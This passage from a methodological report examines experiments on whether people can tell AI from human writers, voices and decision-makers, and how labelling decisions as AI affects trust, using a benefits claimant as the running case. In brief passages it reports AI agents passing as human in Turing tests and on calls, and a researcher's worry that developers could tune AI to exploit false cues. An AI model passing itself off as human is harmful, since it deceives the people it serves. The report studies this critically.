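The first 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate in each one-sided test. The second comes from the 10% risk of failing, split between the two ends. The 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer at 50% accuracy. With this many judgments, the 90% interval extends 2.5 points either side of the result, so the study passes if measured accuracy falls between 47.5% and 52.5%. If true accuracy is 52%, which is well within the margin, the study passes only about 63% of the time. A researcher who expects people to do slightly better than chance therefore needs a larger sample.

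Judgments by the same person are not fully independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes ten judgments and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45. That makes about 1,570, from 157 people. In the agency's study of real claimants, each person judges only their own claim, so this correction isn't needed, but the study has to reach about 1,080 claimants.

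A margin set on accuracy is too lenient when people lean strongly toward one answer. The trusting and suspicious groups have almost the same sensitivity, but the trusting group's 52.5% accuracy is well within 5 points of chance, while the suspicious group's 55% is right at the edge. Setting the margin on d' is safer. For people who don't lean either way, 55% accuracy corresponds to a d' of about 0.25.

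*BEAGLE* (2026) used both kinds of test. In it, 71 people judged whether recordings of code being written came from real students or from BEAGLE, a system that imitates students learning to program. They were right in 450 of 852 judgments (52.8%). The test against chance gave a p-value of 0.053, which the paper treats as a sign that the recordings were hard to tell apart, but a value so close to 0.05 is hardly evidence that people were only guessing. The equivalence test is better evidence. The d' was 0.15, and the test ruled out values beyond ±0.3 (p = 0.038). But its standard error matches what 852 independent judgments would give, and each person made about 12 judgments, which may be correlated. If the correlation between one person's judgments were only 0.05, the p-value would rise to about 0.08 and the test would no longer show equivalence.

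Even a convincing pass shows only that these people couldn't tell the difference, since the texts may contain clues that they missed. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by GPT-5. People's d' was 0.77 when they had to pick the AI answer, but only 0.27 when they had to pick the human one. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both versions of the task. So even if claimants can't tell an agency's AI letters from its caseworkers' letters, the two kinds of letter may still differ.

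### Treating the letters as a sample

Suppose all 157 people judge the same ten letters, and one of the AI letters contains an odd phrase that most of them notice. Recruiting another thousand people would make the researcher more certain about that letter, but not about the agency's other letters. If judgments of the same letter also have a correlation of 0.05, the 1,570 judgments provide only as much information as about 170 independent ones. With the judgments spread over more letters and five readers for each, the study would need about 1,800 judgments of 360 letters. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that with a fixed set of materials, power typically levels off below 100% however many people take part.

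In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, after warning roughly half of them that software would check their work for AI. Judges then saw one piece from each group and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons, with a reported p-value of 0.0002. The p-value is calculated as if every comparison were independent, but there were only 41 pieces. A few unusually convincing pieces by warned writers could account for much of the difference.

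*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends mixed models, regressions that allow for differences between both people and materials. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) used one to test whether people labelled human poems "human" more often than AI poems. The model estimated that people labelled human poems "human" 54% of the time and AI poems 52% of the time, with almost no variation between individual poems. The confidence interval was wide, with an upper end equivalent to about 57% accuracy, so the result doesn't show that people were guessing. For decision letters, a probit model (a regression based on the bell curve) is convenient because its coefficient for the true source is d'.

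Data Colada, a blog about research methods, questions the need for many materials and argues for choosing them mainly to make sure that any effect has the cause the researcher thinks it has. A few carefully matched letters could be enough to test whether one feature, such as a missing medical detail, makes people suspect AI. But a claim about whether claimants can tell AI-mediated decisions from human ones in general needs a broad sample of the agency's letters.

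A study also needs a broad sample of readers. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader correctly identified 108 of 120 introductions to scientific papers, mistaking six AI introductions for human ones and six human ones for AI. That gives a d' of about 2.6 and no bias toward either answer. The result is strong evidence that this reader could distinguish AI introductions from human ones, but not that other readers could.

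### Confidence, "don't know" and mixed decisions

A six-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI" allows five cut-offs. The researcher first counts only "definitely AI" as an "AI" answer, then adds "probably AI", and so on, calculating H and F each time. Plotting H against F gives a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without depending on any one cut-off. An area of 0.5 is what guessing would produce, and 1 means perfect separation. The researcher can also use the curve to check whether impressions of AI and human cases vary equally, an assumption behind d' that can't be tested with yes-or-no answers.

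The area under the ROC curve is also the accuracy to expect if people saw the letters in pairs, one AI and one human, and picked the AI one. This lets researchers compare results from single-letter and paired tests. If d' is 1 and people don't favor either answer, they will be right about 69% of the time with single letters and 76% with pairs.

Confidence ratings can also show whether people know when they are guessing. People are well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Checking this requires numerical ratings, since "probably" doesn't stand for a particular percentage. The researcher groups the answers by confidence and calculates the share correct in each group. If people are right on 58% of the answers they give with 90% confidence and 51% of those they give with 60% confidence, they are badly overconfident,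 though they are still right slightly more often when they are more confident.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. A claimant who correctly believes that AI decides 80% of the agency's claims may be 80% confident that AI made the decision in a letter that contains no clues. In a sample split evenly between AI and human decisions, she will look overconfident. The researcher should either tell participants the share of AI decisions in the sample or weight the results to match the agency's caseload.

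"Don't know" answers are best reported separately, with d' calculated both with and without them. Of Yan and colleagues' 1,572 judgments, 257 were "Not sure", which the published rates count as answers other than "AI". Leaving them out raises H from 31.7% to 37.7% and F from 27.6% to 33.1%, and lowers the bias toward "human" (c) from 0.54 to 0.37, but d' is about 0.12 either way. In this study, people were unsure about AI and human teammates almost equally often. If people who know they can't tell choose "don't know" and the researcher drops their answers, the score describes only the people who had an opinion.

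The formula for d' allows only two kinds of case, so it can't score decisions made partly by AI and partly by a person. One solution is to calculate d' from the clear cases, then report how often people answer "AI" at each level of involvement, from a caseworker working alone to an agent handling everything. If people can detect AI involvement, the share of "AI" answers should rise with each level. Answers about separate tasks need separate scores, because a claimant can be right that AI gathered the evidence but wrong that a person made the decision.

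The cases need to cover the whole range of AI involvement. Tabach scored each opinion piece from 0 to 1 by how much of it matched the chatbot's output word for word. The averages were 0.95 for warned writers and 0.98 for the others. Because nearly all the text was copied, the pieces were of little use for studying how people judge a real mixture of human and AI writing.

### Checking a published claim

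Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to rate news texts on a scale from machine-written to human-written and concluded that "humans cannot reliably tell". Their study is useful for trying out these checks.

1. **Did people judge enough cases of both kinds?** About 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 of the 2,318 were of human texts.
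2. **Can a general leaning explain the result?** H and F together would show this. Loth and colleagues compared the average ratings of human and machine texts, which also works, because a leaning that affects both equally cancels out.
3. **Does "cannot tell" rest on an equivalence test?** The evidence here is a non-significant difference, with a p-value of 0.38. With about 46 judgments of human texts, the 95% interval would extend roughly 0.3 standard deviations either side of the estimate, which is too wide to rule out a small ability.
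4. **Did the analysis allow for repeated judgments and for differences between texts?** The test treated all the judgments as independent, although the typical participant made 12.
5. **Do the totals add up?** The paper reports 1,054 participants who each rated at least five texts. That would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the number reported.
6. **Does the claim match the task?** Participants judged who wrote a news text. Even a flawless version of this study couldn't show whether the warehouse worker can tell who refused his claim.

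## What detection experiments have found

Most detection experiments use chat partners, recorded voices or short online texts, and the participants have nothing at stake. Very little of the evidence comes from institutions. Two studies used real messages to officials and real chats with a company, but neither tested whether people could tell AI from human staff or looked at who had decided a case.

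### Messages to officials and chats with companies

China's Local Leaders Message Board is a website where residents write to local officials and receive a formal reply. Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, chose 20 of these exchanges and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reword them. Each of 220 citizens then rated six replies from officials, three reworded and three original, on five-point scales. The reworded replies scored 0.34 points higher for politeness, 0.27 higher for trust in government and 0.24 higher for making the citizen feel heard. Clarity rose by only 0.10.

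The researchers had told the model to make the replies more polite and empathetic, so the gain in politeness is hardly surprising. They hadn't told it to increase trust. None of the rating scales mentioned AI, so the study can't show whether the citizens noticed the rewording. They responded to the difference between the texts, but people can prefer a warmer letter without wondering why it is warmer. If a benefits agency used AI this way, claimants might well think a considerate official had written the letters.

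Officials can be just as unaware that AI has altered the messages they receive. Zhang and Nie also had 214 civil servants rate citizens' messages, some of which GPT-4o had reworded to remove angry or accusing language. The civil servants rated the reworded messages 0.52 points more polite and 0.07 points less urgent, though the difference in urgency could be due to chance.

The company study was a field experiment, a randomised experiment on people in a real process. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas followed 138 customer-service workers through more than 250,000 chats, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. The company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies to the workers. It switched the tool on for different workers at different times in 2021, and the timing was unrelated to their experience or earlier speed, according to *Web Appendices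 for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. With the tool, workers answered 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy.

In some chats, customers had first dealt with a fully automated chatbot that failed to solve their problem. If the human who took over replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to the bot. Slower replies improved their mood.

This is rare evidence from a real service that customers take humans for machines, but it is indirect. The experiment's two main outcomes, reply time and customer sentiment, don't measure what customers believed. A customer might dislike an instant reply simply because it seems careless. Any customers who suspected a machine were also partly right, since AI had suggested replies to the person typing.

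On the Indian crisis helpline, where all the counsellors were human, slow replies made clients suspicious. People's expectations may explain the difference. Someone who has just left an instant chatbot may assume that another instant reply is also automated, while someone in distress may take a long silence as a sign that nobody is there. Reply speed is therefore an unreliable clue unless the researcher knows what came before the reply.

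### Turing tests with recent models

In a three-party Turing test, a judge chats with two hidden partners, knowing that one is a person and the other is an AI, and then decides which one is the person. A judge who guesses at random will be right half the time on average.

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran a test in which online participants and students tried to tell a human from an AI in five-minute games. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human in 73% of its games, so they were right only 27% of the time. Judges who saw no difference between the partners would have been right about 50% of the time, so these judges did notice a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

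GPT-4.5 did this well only when it was told to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When it had no persona, judges picked it as the human in 36% of games, so they were right 64% of the time. Removing the persona lowered the rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 from 56% to 38%.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result at a university in New Zealand. Their judges used a separate laptop for each partner and could chat for as long as they liked. They took 14 minutes on average, and 36 of the 37 correctly identified the AI, GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers also ran the game on which Alan Turing based his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Only 16 of 37 judges correctly told the man from the woman, so this was much harder than telling the AI from a person.

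In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected judges in Finland to be good at telling a person from a model, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs sharply from the formal written language. Each judge sent questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, and saw the two answers side by side. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final judgments, 17 (47%) were correct, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count either way.

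The researchers had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That standard is lenient with 36 judges. If an uncertain answer counts as half right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 68%.

| Test | AI and its instructions | Time | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego | GPT-4.5, slangy persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
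| UC San Diego | GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 64% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, casual persona | No limit (30 to 100 minutes) | 47% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, formal language | No limit (average 14 minutes) | 97% |

### Why the results differ

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that AI may have passed other tests because of short time limits. Two results count against this. The Finnish judges took longer than most of the New Zealand judges and still did no better than chance. Temtsin and colleagues also describe a repeat of the Jones and Bergen test with 15-minute games, in which judges were right 44% of the time against Llama 3.1 with its persona, the same as in the shorter games. Judges were right 41% of the time against GPT-5 in the longer games, compared with 27% against GPT-4.5 in the shorter ones, but the change of model could explain that improvement.

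In the New Zealand games, duration had no significant effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that duration doesn't matter, because only one judge failed to identify the AI, so accuracy barely varied.

The AI's instructions probably matter more than the time limit. Jones and Bergen tested the same model with and without a persona, and judges' accuracy was 64% without it and 27% with it. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in no more than two sentences, while often making grammatical mistakes, which is not how most students chat. They also told it to pause before answering, which a language model can't do from a prompt alone. Unless the software added a delay, the replies may have arrived faster than a person could type them.

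GPT-4-Turbo is also the oldest of the three OpenAI models in the table. Nobody tested it with the slangy persona or tested ChatGPT 5.2 with the formal instructions, so we can't tell how much of the New Zealand result came from the model and how much from the prompt.

Judges may also do better when they share something with the human partner. In the New Zealand study, judges and their human partners came from the same university. In the Jones and Bergen test, students were right in 31% of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona, compared with 24% for online participants. The students were at UC San Diego, so they may have been able to ask each other about campus life. A claimant may similarly be able to ask a caseworker about a local office they both know or an earlier call they both remember, but an AI system with access to the case file could answer many of those questions too.

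### False cues in text

The Finnish judges explained their choice after every question, so the researchers could see which clues had helped. Half the judges started with language, looking at grammar, slang or typing errors. This was the worst strategy. In the 58 rounds where judges relied mainly on language, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by 35 percentage points.

Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. They treated it as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, and were right in two, wrong in 15 and unsure in six. One judge decided a reply was human because it was missing a comma and used a spoken form of a verb.

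The prompt partly explains the result. The researchers had asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as human, and those instructions called for incomplete sentences, everyday expressions and small hesitations. The human players had only minimal instructions, and some presumably wrote more carefully because they were taking part in a university study.

Judges did better when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings. In those rounds, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 14 points. When judges tested the known limits of language models, the margin was 29 points, but they did this in only 24 rounds, and the result just missed statistical significance. These comparisons are tentative because the two researchers who sorted the rounds by strategy initially disagreed on 39% of them.

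People made similar mistakes several years earlier. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes a study of profiles from the dating site OkCupid, the home-rental site Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru. Readers correctly identified human and AI profiles 50% to 52% of the time, with no meaningful difference between the sites. The models are now out of date, but the pattern of errors is still useful. Readers tended to agree with one another even when they were wrong. They thought humans had written the profiles that had correct grammar, used "I", mentioned family or sounded conversational.

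Asking more people doesn't help when they share the same false cues. If one claimant thinks a human wrote a conversational letter, most others probably will too, and a majority vote will repeat the mistake. Jeff Hancock, one of the researchers, worries that developers could tune AI to exploit these assumptions so that it seems "more human than human".

Official letters rarely contain slang, family stories or missing commas, so claimants who look for these signs of a human writer may mistake caseworkers' letters for AI-written ones.

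### Voices on a scam call

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people in the United States 16 recordings of the start of a scam call, such as a warning about a compromised bank account. Two men and two synthetic voices read the same scripts, once calmly and once urgently. The scripts included every "um" and stumble, so listeners couldn't use these to tell which voices were synthetic. Each recording lasted 10 to 15 seconds, after which listeners answered "AI", "human" or "uncertain".

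Listeners gave 132 correct answers out of 352, or 37.5%. The researchers conclude that people did reliably worse than random guessing, but this goes too far because the researchers counted "uncertain" as wrong. A listener who answered "uncertain" for a quarter of the recordings and guessed the rest would also be right 37.5% of the time on average. Sensitivity (d') was about zero, which fits guessing better than a systematic error.

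The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI recordings and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Listeners took pauses, breathing and emotion as signs of a human, and a flat or very smooth voice as a sign of AI. They were often very confident in wrong answers. Cybersecurity awareness training did not seem to help. Listeners who had taken part in it averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

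All the human recordings came from two men, so the result may depend heavily on their particular voices. The men were also reading aloud, which makes many people sound stiff. That is less of a flaw for studying institutions, because an agency's interviewer may read the same questions from a screen forty times a week and could also sound like a machine.

Some listeners ignored the voice and relied on what they thought banks do. One decided that a recording was "definitely AI generated by that particular bank for customer services". This listener was guessing from an assumed base rate and would give the same answer for every call from that bank.

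### Recognising an AI agent on video

The result for video looks very different. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* covers 200 video calls in which an AI agent with a synthetic face and voice presented itself as human, in roles such as a hiring manager or party planner. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI. Another 13% said it took them 10 to 30 seconds, and 1% said they hadn't realised at all.

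The researchers had told participants the truth before asking, so hindsight probably inflated these figures. Another reason for doubt is that the agents spoke for an average of 17.3 seconds at a time, so after ten seconds many participants would not have heard the end of a typical first turn. One person who reported needing more than five minutes also described mouth movements that gave the agent away "from the very beginning". That person may have misread the question or not clearly remembered when they became suspicious.

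There were also no calls with human partners, so there was no false-alarm rate. Therefore, d' can't be calculated from the 80.5%, and that figure isn't comparable with the 37.5% for scam calls.

Still, it is plausible that most participants noticed. Many named specific faults, most often unnatural movement, followed by tone of voice and odd facial expressions. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to start answering, while people speaking English usually take about a quarter of a second. Participants rated the agents' appearance as less realistic than their voices or conversation.

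The researchers have made the recordings public, so others could check the claim without relying on memory. They could look for people who raised the subject during the call or began speaking to the agent as they would to a machine. This would still miss participants who noticed but didn't show it.

### How seldom people suspect AI

In all these chat and voice tests, the researchers had told participants to expect an AI. People who read everyday messages get no such warning. Zhu and Molnar asked people to imagine receiving an email from someone named Alex. Participants who were told nothing about the email's origin judged Alex as favourably as those who were told Alex had written it. The emails included a nanny's job application and a data analyst's cover letter. The messages were AI-generated, according to the University of Michigan, where Molnar works.

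Zhu and Molnar never asked this group whether they suspected AI. They inferred it from a simple formula, in which someone who isn't sure about the source forms an impression between the two extremes:

impression when unsure = (1 − p) × impression of a human writer + p × impression of an AI user

Here p is the probability that the reader gives to AI. With the average ratings from the email experiment (0.39 for a human writer, −0.94 for an AI user and 0.13 for a possible AI user), this gives

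p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.20

People who had been reminded about AI judged Alex as if there were a 20% chance that AI had written the email. Those who heard nothing about AI rated Alex slightly above the known human writer, which implies that they judged Alex as if that chance were about zero.

Zhu and Molnar regard even the 20% group as too generous, because 46% of their participants had themselves used AI to write a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who used AI once in that time may have written fifty other messages without it. The share of messages written by AI could therefore be far below 46%, and 20% might be a reasonable guess, although an estimate of zero is harder to defend.

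The formula also assumes that people who suspect AI rate the sender lower. Some readers may have mildly suspected AI but given Alex the benefit of the doubt.

*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports a second experiment, run seven months after the first with 654 new participants and different messages, including an apology for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. People who were told nothing again assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a known human writer. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else, which surprised the researchers.

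We can learn little about hiring decisions even from the job applications, because the applicant was the sender. A manager can compare a cover letter with many others and loses little by misjudging one, whereas a rejected applicant reading the employer's reply has only that message and cares a great deal about it. Molnar told Dolan that the team is now testing whether people become more suspicious when the stakes are high, as in hiring or grading.

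### What carries over to a claim

The online profiles are the nearest comparison to the warehouse worker's denial letter, since in both cases people read a short text and can't ask its writer anything. Readers of the profiles scored at chance or barely above it. Claimants will probably find it at least as hard to tell who wrote a letter, because a template removes most of the variation that a profile allows, though knowing their own case may help them. None of these experiments tested whether people can tell who made a decision, so we can't use them to estimate how often the worker would be right about who refused his claim.

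The results on spontaneous suspicion apply only partly to the worker. Without a prompt, he may well assume that a person handled his claim, as Zhu and Molnar's readers did with Alex's emails. But unlike those readers, he has reason to be upset, and losing his benefit might make him think about the process for the first time. A study of imagined emails can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

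A phone interview gives the worker more to judge from than the scam recordings did, but less than the video calls. He can ask questions and listen for several minutes, which the 22 listeners couldn't do. But he can't see a face, and two of the three faults that participants in the video calls named most often were visual. If the agency's AI takes nearly four seconds to answer each time, he will probably notice something odd, though he may blame the phone line. A faster system would remove that clue. For a fair comparison, the test also needs human interviewers who read from the same script.

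The evidence is strongest for a claims chat, but the headline figure of 73% is a poor guide to it. That figure comes from telling the model to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, which a benefits agency has little reason to do. GPT-4.5 without a persona is a better comparison, and judges identified it as AI 64% of the time. However, they had a human partner to compare it with, which a claimant doesn't have. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, 64% in a paired test corresponds to a d' of about 0.5, or 60% correct when people judge one partner at a time and don't lean towards either answer.

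Even 60% may be too high for claimants who aren't looking for AI. Judges in a Turing test spend the whole conversation trying to detect it, whereas claimants are trying to find out when they will be paid. In the online groups of three that worked on a shared task with some undisclosed AI teammates, people were barely more likely to call an AI teammate "AI" than to call a human teammate "AI".

Many claims chats also start with a chatbot and pass difficult cases to staff. The customer-service experiment suggests that some claimants will believe a machine is still answering after a person has taken over. A researcher could test this by asking claimants at the end of the chat whether and when a person had joined, then comparing their answers with the handover time in the log.

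## Testing how the belief that AI decided affects trust and conduct

Keith Magnuson reacted strongly once he learned that AI had been involved in his refusals. Attribution experiments measure this kind of reaction by keeping the decision the same and varying only who or what is said to have made it.

### What a label can show

An attribution experiment measures the effect of the label alone. It doesn't show how people would react to real AI decisions, which may arrive faster, give different reasons or contain different mistakes. It also doesn't show how many people would have thought of AI without the label.

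A label can only change the beliefs of people who read it and accept it. Suppose an agency tells 1,000 refused claimants that AI decided their claims, and 400 of them skip that line or don't believe it. If believing it lowers trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, average trust in the whole group falls by only 6 points:

average effect of the label = share of people whose belief it changes × effect of the new belief

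To estimate the share of people who accepted the label, the researcher ends the study by asking both groups who made the decision. She subtracts the percentage who answer "AI" in the human-label group from the percentage in the AI-label group. Dividing the 6-point difference in trust by this share, 0.6, recovers the 10-point effect. This works only if the label affects trust solely by changing beliefs about who decided. If some claimants don't believe the label but think less of the agency for including it, the calculation overstates the effect. Even when the calculation works, the result applies to the 600 who accepted the label, and the other 400 might react differently if something convinced them.

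The result also depends on what people believed beforehand. Rotterdam School of Management (2022) reports that customers who weren't told who decided their application assumed that a person did. Telling such customers that a person decided changes little, so nearly all the effect comes from the AI label.

Some job applicants tend to assume that an algorithm assessed them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, surveyed 1,421 people who had applied for jobs through Equalture, a company that assesses applicants with games. Equalture hadn't mentioned who or what did the assessing. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), the average answer was 4.69, so learning that a person had assessed them might have surprised these applicants more than learning that an algorithm had.

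### Trust, fairness and satisfaction

The question "Do you trust AI decisions?" is too vague to be useful because it doesn't distinguish between the opinions the warehouse worker could have about the refusal of his claim. Trust in the decision is whether he thinks the refusal is correct. Trust in the institution is whether he expects the agency to handle his next claim properly. Perceived fairness is whether he thinks the agency treated him fairly, and satisfaction is how pleased he is with the outcome or the service.

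These opinions can conflict. The worker may accept that he doesn't meet the rules but think it unfair that nobody contacted his surgeon. Someone whose claim the agency approved by mistake may be delighted with the money but trust the agency less.

Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and distinguished several meanings of fairness: distributive (who gets what), procedural (whether the process is consistent and open to correction, for example), informational (whether people get an explanation) and interpersonal (whether the system respects privacy and avoids protected data). They found that researchers used these terms inconsistently. Some computer scientists, for instance, used "procedural fairness" only to mean which personal facts a model takes into account. Two experiments on "fairness" may therefore get different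 results because they measured different things.

### Acceptance and rejection

In ten studies reported in *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues told participants that either an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected their application, for instance for a loan or a membership, and then asked what they thought of the company. Accepted applicants thought less well of the company when an algorithm, rather than an employee, had accepted them. The difference was smaller among rejected applicants.

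The design needs both acceptances and rejections, each labeled as a human decision for some applicants and an algorithmic one for others. Suppose, with invented ratings out of 7, that accepted applicants give the company 6.0 when the decision is labeled human and 5.4 when it is labeled algorithmic, while rejected applicants give it 3.0 and 2.9. The algorithmic label lowers the rating by 0.6 points among accepted applicants and 0.1 among rejected ones, and the researcher tests whether that 0.5-point difference is larger than chance would produce.

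The researchers attribute the pattern to the way people protect their self-esteem. An applicant accepted by an employee can easily think that the employee saw something special in her, while an algorithm's approval makes her feel more like a number. Rejected applicants want to blame someone else, and they can do that whether a person or an algorithm decided. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms*, Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, said that rejected applicants "just use different strategies to externalize the outcome".

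A researcher repeating the experiment should check whether rejected applicants already rate the company near the bottom of the scale. If so, they have little room to rate it lower for using an algorithm, which could explain the result.

Rotterdam School of Management reports that telling customers a person oversaw the algorithm didn't remove the difference among accepted applicants, but giving the algorithm a human-like name or picture improved reactions. This is uncomfortable because an institution could win more goodwill by making its software seem human than by having a person oversee it.

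The findings matter for health insurers, which use AI far more readily to approve treatment than to deny it. If patients react like Yalcin's customers, approvals by AI may earn insurers slightly less goodwill than approvals by people, and a study of only refused patients would miss this. But patients who need an injection may be so concerned with getting it that they hardly care whether a person or an AI decided, and studies of loan and membership applications can't show whether that is true.

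### Why the results disagree

Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler ran an online job-application exercise in which nearly 250 people were accepted or rejected for a role they wanted. The decision came from an algorithm, a hiring manager or a manager using an algorithm. Participants' ratings of fairness did not seem to depend on which of these made the decision, according to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*.

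The Kansas hiring study could easily have missed a real effect. With about 83 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends about 0.3 standard deviations either side of the estimate. In the loan experiment by Mok and colleagues, people rated the statistical model 0.33 standard deviations less fair than the analyst. If the true effect in hiring were the same size, a study as small as the Kansas one would detect it only about 57% of the time.

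Piercy and Baumler did find an effect when they told some participants that the decider had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This claim improved ratings of the manager, with or without an algorithm, but made ratings of the algorithm alone worse than saying nothing did. Praising an algorithm can therefore make people object to it even when they otherwise have no strong objection. Giving a reason for the decision, such as a qualification the applicant lacked, helped.

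The setting probably matters as well. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, eleven were about criminal justice, mostly predictions of whether defendants would cause trouble before trial. Seven were about decisions at work, and others covered loans, university admissions, charity donations, news recommendations and advertising. A defendant who may go to jail has stronger reasons to want a human to listen than someone choosing which news story to read. A benefits agency could therefore learn little about its claimants from an average over all these settings.

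At least 23 of the studies took place in the United States, and almost all the data came from Western democracies. The researchers finished their search in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People who now use AI every day may judge it more or less favorably, so an agency shouldn't rely on those older ratings.

### Claimants and everyone else

The experiment closest to the warehouse worker's case asked people who claim benefits whether they would want AI to decide. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) surveyed 987 people in the United States, about 20% of whom received welfare benefits. Participants compared public servants, who took eight weeks to decide a claim, with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. They rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and error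 on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

This is closer to a conjoint experiment rather than an attribution experiment, because the AI has its own speed and error rate. A conjoint experiment randomly varies several features to measure how much weight people give each one. Here the researchers could compare the weight people gave to a shorter wait and to wrongful rejections.

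Among the 506 Americans who answered for themselves, cutting the wait by a week made up for an extra 2.4 percentage points of wrongful rejections. In a second survey, of 1,462 people in the United Kingdom, the figure was 5 points. These figures are ratios between two slopes and don't mean that most people preferred AI on those terms.

The British figure is about twice the American one, but the surveys also started from different waits, four weeks in Britain and eight in the US. In both countries, respondents would accept about 10 points of extra wrongful rejections to halve the wait. This may be a coincidence, since the surveys also differed in the benefit and the range of errors. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that people will always accept 5 extra points for each week saved.

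Claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 in the United States and 5.7 in the United Kingdom. The gap is modest, and a representative sample almost hides it because most respondents are not claimants. Claimants made up 21% of the Americans answering for themselves, so the overall average was only about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points from the claimants'. An agency that set its policy by the overall average would mostly be following the views of non-claimants.

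Non-claimants who were asked to imagine being claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the American survey. They overestimated it by 4.2 points in the British survey, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed the non-claimants' answers almost exactly. The non-claimants' errors are a good reason to doubt vignette experiments, in which people react to a described case, that ask the general public to imagine being on benefits.

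Nearly half the British sample were claiming Universal Credit, the benefit in the question, so they knew what a delay or wrongful rejection would mean for them. Even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, participants leaned slightly towards the public servants, averaging 45.4.

Some British participants also read that claimants could seek redress if they felt their claim had been unfairly rejected. They believed this, but it made no measurable difference to their preferences. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) later reported results for 3,249 people. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), information about a possible appeal to human administrators slightly increased trust in that study but did little to change people's overall view of AI. The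 right to appeal may matter more to people whose claims have been refused than to people comparing hypothetical systems.

The British survey also asked whether each system would raise or lower trust in the government. People who disliked a system tended to say it would lower their trust, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. But they answered both questions about the same imaginary system, and someone who dislikes a system will probably rate it poorly on every question. To find out whether AI decisions actually reduce trust, researchers would need to measure it before and after an agency introduced them.

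### The order of the questions

When a survey asks about both AI and human deciders, the order of the questions can change the answers. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. They randomly varied which question came first. People asked about AI first were more worried about human recruiters (University of Exeter, *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*), and people asked about human recruiters first were less worried about AI (University of Exeter, *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*).

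Researchers usually deal with order effects by asking half the sample in each order and averaging, but that doesn't work here because both orders make AI look better relative to humans. Suppose people asked about AI first rate their worry at 6 out of 10, and people asked about humans first rate theirs at 5. If both ratings move to 5.5 when the question comes second, the gap is 0.5 in either order and on average, although people who had answered only one question would differ by a full point.

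The simplest remedy is to analyse only each person's first answer, or to ask each person about only one decider. This reduces statistical power, because people no longer serve as their own comparison, but it is the right measure for most claimants, who receive one decision from one source. Asking people to compare deciders makes more sense when they face a choice, such as voting on whether an agency should automate its claims.

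The welfare surveys used a single scale with the public servant at one end and the AI program at the other, so every answer was a comparison. The results are best read as preferences between the two systems, and they don't show how much a claimant would trust an AI decision if nobody had mentioned the human alternative.

### Presenting oneself to a machine

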